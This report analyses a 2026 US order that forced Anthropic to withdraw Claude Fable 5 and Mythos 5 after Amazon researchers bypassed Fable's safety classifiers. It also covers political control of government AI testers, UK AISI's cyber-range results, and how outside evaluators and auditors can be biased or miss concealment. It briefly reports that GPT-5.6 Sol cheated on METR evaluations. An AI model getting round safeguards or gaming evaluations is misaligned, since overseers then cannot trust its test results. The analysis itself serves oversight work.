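In June 2026, American officials used export rules to force Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the White House soon learned of it. Most of the public evidence about what happened next comes from unnamed sources in government and close to the companies, who contradict each other on several points.

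Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, would divert risky questions from Fable to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers offered rewards had found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic warned that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely.

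### From a research finding to a government order

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding | Unnamed sources familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June, morning | Bessent and senior White House staff met | Unnamed officials |
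| 12 June, about 1pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, before the order | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had three calls with officials | Unnamed officials |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The Commerce Department's order arrived | Anthropic |
| 12 June, by 10pm | Users lost access | Press reports |
| 26 June | The department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Letter seen by the press |
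| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Anthropic |

Accounts differ on how the finding reached Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two sources familiar with Amazon who said Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering a government request for feedback, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Both could be true if the officials asked for more during the call. It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't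 name, called officials that evening and the next morning.

Bessent led the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system, but he needed someone else to check a technical claim. A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". Another unnamed official said that the government did its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Neither official described the tests or gave a result. If the check came before the order, it must have been quick, because Jassy's conversation took place only about a day before the letter.

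Officials told Politico they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of a request made around noon. During the calls, he argued that the bypass was specific and much less serious than a general jailbreak. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.

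The 90-minute deadline is also disputed. Axios' Anthropic source said it was set in a 1pm call, so it would have expired at 2:30pm, almost three hours before the order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places it in the order, which would make the deadline about 6:50pm. The earlier time is more likely, since The Decoder was summarising other outlets' reporting. No official has publicly confirmed either version.

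The order came as a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg (2026), which obtained the text, it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Axios' unnamed official, Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out this effect, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

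### Four readings of the same finding

| Who | What the bypass exposed | Whether Fable was unusual | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Information that could help a cyberattack | Jassy was worried about every leading model | Amazon hasn't said publicly |
| Administration officials | A threat to national security | Yes, because no other model had passed the level of Mythos | An immediate fix or withdrawal |
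| Anthropic | Routine defensive work | No, because weaker models could do the same | No recall |
| Outside security researchers | Help that defenders need | No, because they got similar help from other models | An end to the restrictions and an open process for assessing risks |

Amazon's interpretation comes from the unnamed sources in Herrera and Nolan's account, and the officials' comes mostly from unnamed officials. Anthropic and the outside researchers gave theirs in writing.

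The first disagreement was about whether the bypass was narrow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said the company had seen only a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. That sounds more serious than what the first statement described, though Anthropic still considered it harmless.

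Officials don't seem to have claimed that Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, but they could have worried that a small hole found within days meant there were larger ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 10% chance the safeguards have a serious hole. If testers are twice as likely to find a minor bypass when there is a serious hole, finding a bypass raises the estimate to 18%. But if they always find a bypass when there is a serious hole, and find one 95% of the time when there isn't, the estimate rises only to about 10.5%. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected jailbreaks, which supports the smaller increase. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had published three days earlier, was probably more worrying than Amazon's finding.

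The second disagreement, about other models, is easier to test. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon had the original report and could have repeated the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

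Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter making a similar case. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). It is unclear how many had read Amazon's report. Many used AI models in their own work, so they had relevant experience but also something to lose from restrictions.

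An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason for treating Fable as special, which was that other models didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official's claim is about what the model could do without its safeguards, and Anthropic's comparison is about what Amazon's technique had unlocked, so both can be true. The open letter disputed the official's claim too, calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Anthropic couldn't comfortably agree with its defenders on this, because it advertised Mythos 5 as better at such work than any other model.

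The third disagreement was about how much risk to accept, which more testing would not have settled. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he wouldn't withdraw a model with a known weakness. An official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), and fixing the bypass would not have met that condition.

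On the available evidence, Anthropic and the outside researchers had the stronger argument about the finding itself. The officials may have had a reasonable argument for more caution with the underlying model, but Amazon's report added little to it. They could have made that argument before the launch, when they were discussing the release with Anthropic.

### Amazon's position

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares. As an investor, Amazon stood to lose if the government blocked Anthropic's best product. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the value of companies like Anthropic depends on customers worldwide adopting their most advanced models.

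Amazon was also selling access to Fable through its cloud service, and advertised the model as having "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use". It would lose sales if Fable were withdrawn, but it might lose them too if its customers suffered a cyberattack. After such an attack, Amazon would have looked bad if its own researchers had already found a weakness and it had said nothing. Amazon also develops models that compete with Anthropic's, so it could gain if customers had to switch.

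These interests conflict, and no public evidence shows which of them, if any, motivated Jassy. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he also warned Bessent about other laboratories' models, and that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic. Both details suggest that he wasn't trying to damage a rival, though they come from people likely to defend the company. Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, but he almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were tense.

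Jassy's rank probably mattered more than his motives. He could speak to a cabinet member on the day he raised the problem, whereas an ordinary security researcher would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited for a reply. Bessent heard about the bypass from the head of a company that invested in Anthropic and ran its models, which must have made the warning hard to ignore, though it didn't make the finding more serious.

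### The earlier quarrel and the "last resort"

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When they failed to agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). After the June order, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

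David Sacks, the former AI czar, and an unnamed White House official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. There is no direct evidence against them, and the White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic that spring. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with it, to limit GPT-5.6. That suggests officials were worried about powerful cyber models in general, although they treated OpenAI more gently.

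A newer dispute, over who would get access to Mythos, probably mattered more. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access and later disclosed about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied there was any basis for such a link. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Axios reported that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case, but a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the telecom company without being threatened.

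*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The scope of the order gives the source some support, because a concern about foreign access explains the inclusion of Mythos 5 better than Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards does. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic was already limiting who could use it. But officials may have listed both simply because they were the same underlying model.

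Personal irritation also affected the officials' judgement, by their own account. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt that "they screwed us". Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, suggested that the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". A developer's willingness to fix problems is relevant to whether officials can trust it with a dangerous model, but its tone on the phone is poor evidence of what the model can do.

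A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Accounts also differ on whether the government approved Fable's release before launch. Anthropic says it explicitly did, while people close to the company told reporters only that the government hadn't objected.

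The claim that nothing else was left to try is hard to accept. Anthropic and the government later spent more than two weeks on a fix, so nobody could reasonably have expected one in 90 minutes. Withdrawal was therefore the only way to comply in time. Officials could have sent Anthropic a written copy of Amazon's report and allowed it a weekend to respond, unless they had evidence of an attack under way. They haven't made any such evidence public.

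### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Axios' unnamed official said CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then made further fixes, which agency heads gradually approved. Technical staff therefore had much more influence over the models' return than they appear to have had over the removal.

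On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 approved US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right in his letter to change the list "at any time". Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives Lutnick's account of the terms, under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations.

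Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier inconveniences ordinary users for a very small gain in security.

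Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have held this view and still rejected the first fixes, since strong safeguards can have a vulnerability. The claim fits less well with the idea that the original safeguards left an emergency. Both accounts of CAISI's view are second-hand, one from a company that wanted its model back and the other from an official defending the shutdown.

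### What the proposed remedies would have changed

The Atlantic Council proposes published criteria, a written finding, a right of appeal and automatic expiry of emergency orders.

With published criteria, officials could have compared Amazon's report with a stated level of severity in the discussions on 11 and 12 June, and Anthropic would have known in advance what might trigger an order and how much notice it would get. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, based on Anthropic's evidence. But Anthropic is helping to write the scale, and officials who worry about the underlying model might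 choose different criteria.

A written technical finding between the NSA's check and Lutnick's letter would probably have made the most difference, because officials would have had to specify whether they were acting on the bypass, the model's general abilities or suspected Chinese access. Anthropic could then have answered the right concern. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to make such findings before the Commerce Department enforces a restriction, but it also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement. Writing a finding takes time, but even a one-page version would have been better than verbal evidence.

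The council also wants the finding to reach congressional committees within 48 hours, which would have been by the evening of 14 June. On 18 June, four House members from both parties were still asking Lutnick who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

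An appeal could have changed the 19 days of private negotiation only if it produced a decision within days, because Anthropic was losing customers every day. Anthropic had plausible legal arguments. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". But Anthropic might still have preferred to negotiate, because it needed the officials' goodwill for its next release.

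Automatic expiry would have changed the least. The council suggests that emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That limit would have fallen on 12 July, after Fable had already returned on 1 July. Still, a known end date might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks and perhaps led it to promise less. A seven-day limit would have forced officials to produce new evidence by 19 June, while the two sides were still negotiating.

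## Political control of government testing bodies

Findings from government testers are less trustworthy if politicians have influenced them, which politicians can do without changing any scores. They appoint the testers' director, set the budget, and decide which dangers the testers study, whom they report to and what they may publish. They can also affect whether developers hand over a model for testing. Between 2025 and late 2026, American officials used most of these powers over the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. No public account describes an official altering one of its results.

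### Directors and subjects

The centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its main role stayed more or less the same, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers who follow such a list can report every result honestly and still miss other dangers, such as a model that resists its operators' control.

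Lutnick also told the centre to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. This makes testing awkward, because staff who find a serious fault in an American model give foreign regulators a reason for the rules the centre is supposed to oppose. Earlier in 2025, staff were told to prioritise reducing ideological bias in models, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

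In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct its AI-testing unit. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department said it chose another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still settling in (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Some officials blamed his departure on the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

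A director who once worked for a developer could have a real conflict of interest, but officials would normally check for that before hiring. Whatever the reason, later directors had grounds to think they could lose their job over links to an unpopular company. They might then hesitate over a finding that favoured Anthropic, even if it was correct.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. This is weaker evidence of political control, since people resign for many reasons. The head of the centre's parent institute became acting director while keeping his main job, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November. A part-time head probably has less time to argue with the White House about a report.

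### A small budget and no public reports

The centre gets about $10 million a year. At the prices EquiStamp found, buying twenty unpublished software flaws for one test would use 10% to 20% of that, and the test might become too easy for new models within months. Developers can supply some of the missing resources, as Anthropic did when it promised computing power for government research, but then the testers depend on a company they test. OpenAI has asked the government to give the centre more resources. OpenAI may want competent testers, or it may prefer a civilian body it knows to the intelligence agencies.

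Officials also restricted what the centre could tell the public. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* found that the Commerce Department's announcement of the agreements had disappeared from its website within six days. According to Hindustan Times, White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished the executive order on frontier models. As far as anyone has reported, the agreements themselves stayed in force.

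In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, halted the centre's public reports. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

Attackers could use a detailed report on cyber abilities to choose a model, which is a reasonable case for leaving out some details but hardly explains why all reports had to stop. Officials finished the framework for reviewing models in August, yet the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. The administration has also declined to release documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

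A complete halt to publication is less misleading than a selective one. If the centre tests ten models, finds serious faults in three, and officials release only the seven clean reports, the public sees a perfect record even though everything in those reports is true. When officials release nothing, people at least know that results are missing. The bigger risk may therefore come when publication resumes, if officials can choose which reports to approve.

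### Closer to the White House

In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same arrangement.

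Cairncross and Kratsios run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the testers report to them, the officials who negotiate a model's launch will also supervise the staff who measure its dangers. An official who has nearly promised a company a July launch might not want a bad test result in late June. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Such interference would be harder to check because the arrangement is informal, so Congress has no written instructions to examine.

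Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Events in June strengthen the case. A national security memo early that month discussed AI threats but did not mention the centre, and the centre's staff seem to have had little say when officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 later in June. A tester in the meetings before Lutnick sent his order could have asked whether weaker models could do the same things.

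In 1983 the National Research Council also advised keeping risk assessors close to decision-makers, but it recommended publishing their assessment. If the centre published its findings, its closeness to the White House would be much less worrying, because outsiders could compare the findings with the decision. The centre's budget was still $10 million in November.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

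The Associated Press puts UK AISI's annual budget at roughly $80 million, about eight times the US centre's. The same twenty software flaws would cost AISI about 1% to 3% of that. AISI can therefore build much harder tests without help from the companies.

The AI Security Institute's legal position is not much stronger, though. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so ministers can redirect it without a new law. They did so in February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Parliament's access to the institute can also be slow. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone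 unconfirmed for almost two months.

British ministers have let AISI publish its findings. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats, including that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. AISI also admitted that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended.

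Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the findings before the public did, according to the Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* (TRT Haber). He gave a statement on keeping AI under human control the day before AISI published the findings. On the same day, AISI's leaders published a letter to him warning that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards could control more powerful systems (Inc. Russia). The letter went well beyond the risks on Kyle's list, which evidently didn't stop AISI from studying loss of control. But Burnham was already calling for international safety standards, and alarming findings help his case. Publishing something that embarrassed the government would be better evidence of AISI's independence.

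### Washington asks to go first

AISI's main weakness is that it relies on developers to give it models voluntarily. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which the Financial Times called a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*).

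On 24 September, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. AISI had tested Astra before its launch that month, which is consistent with such a policy if the US government had already tested the model.

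Bloomberg described a stricter request, under which developers had to withhold models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Requiring approval could block AISI's access indefinitely. A queue would only delay it, but could still leave AISI no time before launch if American testers took the full 30 days and the developer released the model straight afterwards.

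AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had reassured MPs that its "trusted relationships" still let it test important models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require tests before a model went on sale in Britain, but it couldn't stop the United States from blocking exports, as the US did with Fable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that AISI has more capacity than the American centre. Shutting AISI out would therefore also deprive American officials of some of the best test results.

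On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan told Bloomberg that he was very confident about the next models, but that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI has since confirmed that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. This shows that AISI regained access to one company's model, but not whether American testers had access first.

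### Judging the people who build the technology

Even well-funded, independent government testers can face safety requirements that they can't test directly. The sociologist John Downer described this problem in *Trust and Technology* (2010), a study of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft. A critical system should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flying hours. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, so engineers combine smaller tests, calculations and experience, and someone has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

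The people best placed to judge an aircraft are often its designers, because they know things that were never written down. The FAA therefore lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on the agency's behalf. Downer argued that regulators who cannot judge a technology instead judge the competence, record and honesty of the people who build it. On this view, delegation isn't necessarily a sign of corruption, and a more independent regulator would still have to trust someone.

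The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such trust can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's staff, but 79 of 91 by late 2016. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful that year, and key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general they hadn't known about the change.

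Boeing also managed the employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey cited in a House committee's report on the crashes, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator that relies on the judgement of a company's employees needs to know when the company is pressuring them and when the design has changed, though FAA engineers might have missed the danger even if they had done all the work themselves. Congress, which had encouraged the FAA to delegate more, tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it at large manufacturers, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.

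Downer's argument fits several episodes in AI. In the dispute over Fable, many of the officials' complaints were about Anthropic's attitude. AISI's November letter relied heavily on developers' internal estimates, as AISI acknowledged. Governments that rule out people who have worked for a developer, as the White House may have done with Burns, also lose some of the people who know best what to ask.

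But government testers can run an AI model themselves, which is much easier than building and crashing their own aircraft. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so AISI could repeat the test and compare the result with older models. Officials with access can judge a particular ability directly, but not a model's behaviour across millions of uses, which is more like the billion flying hours. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer attributes the reliability of airliners largely to slow changes in design and decades of learning from crashes. AI developers release new models every few months, so officials have a much shorter record to learn from.

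The FAA could also take back the certification power it had delegated. In November 2019 it announced that only its own staff would issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. CAISI and AISI have no certificate to withhold, because developers don't need one from either body to launch a model.

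## Outside evaluators and auditors

Private evaluators can't block a release by withholding certification either, and they usually need the developer's consent to see anything that a customer can't. The developer can therefore influence an assessment before anyone writes up the results. It picks the evaluator, sometimes pays for the work, decides which models and documents to show and for how long, and may keep some control over publication.

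Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside evaluators' arrangements with AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. The few who got more usually signed individual contracts with the developer, and outsiders could rarely read the terms. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers couldn't ask those evaluators whether the card summarized their work fairly.

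A company can bias the result by choosing the evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true risk from a model is 5%, and that five competent evaluators would produce estimates normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An evaluator picked at random would give an estimate of 5% on average. If the company can guess which evaluator will give the lowest estimate and hires that one, the estimate will average about 2.7%, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

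The scope of an evaluation matters too, because a correct finding about one system can give a wrong impression of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Developers run many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator who sees only the public product may correctly report that it is well controlled and miss a more dangerous internal model. The report can also go out of date within days if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Good safeguards on a public product achieve little if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server.

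A developer can also give the evaluator too little time, or insist on approving the report before it is published. If the developer has to approve it, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or wasn't allowed to publish them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best experimental evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from Indian factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom the plant hired and paid.

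Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Even so, some evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while measuring the pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

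The study covered 473 plants around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a reformed one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and a small profit.
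- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know about the checks. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because those attracted less attention. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a rate of about 6%.

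A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Every plant in the reformed group got the same package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the checks. Duflo and colleagues think the accuracy bonus helped independently, since auditors' reports improved further after it began, but that evidence isn't experimental. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work despite the checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor will be tempted to make up the readings.

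The reform seems to have made the same firms report more truthfully, rather than attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, those under the reformed system were more truthful.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors did. METR, for example, published its unwelcome findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The Gujarat experiment is still relevant because the state already had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI auditors, such as qualifications, certificates and limits on repeat work, and they weren't enough as long as the plant chose and paid the auditor.

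Spot checks would be easier in AI than in Gujarat. Pollution changes from day to day, so a second reading ten days later can differ even if the first was accurate, whereas a second evaluator can test an identical copy of a model. But a 20% chance of a check might be too low for AI. If each plant had that chance independently, a Gujarat audit team with 15 plants, the legal maximum, had less than a 4% chance of never being checked. An AI evaluator who assessed three models a year would have about a 50% chance of going the whole year without a check.

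Rewarding accuracy would be harder. Two laboratories that measure the same water sample should roughly agree, but evaluators can honestly disagree about how to interpret a model's behaviour, as METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon illustrate. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, they might report whatever they expected the other to say. Random assignment also requires a pool of suitable evaluators, but only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

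The biggest difference may be the regulator. Gujarat's pollution board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it usually kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up the most. No American regulator has a clear duty to act on an alarming report about an AI model, although officials improvised with export controls in the case of Claude Fable 5. Better reports might therefore change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed that of Gujarat's plants. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, or even to pollution rules in other countries.

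### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who spends three weeks sending questions to a model can support only modest conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor saw and how much the auditor had to trust the company about the rest.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
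| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of test logs; records of computing use and release decisions; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
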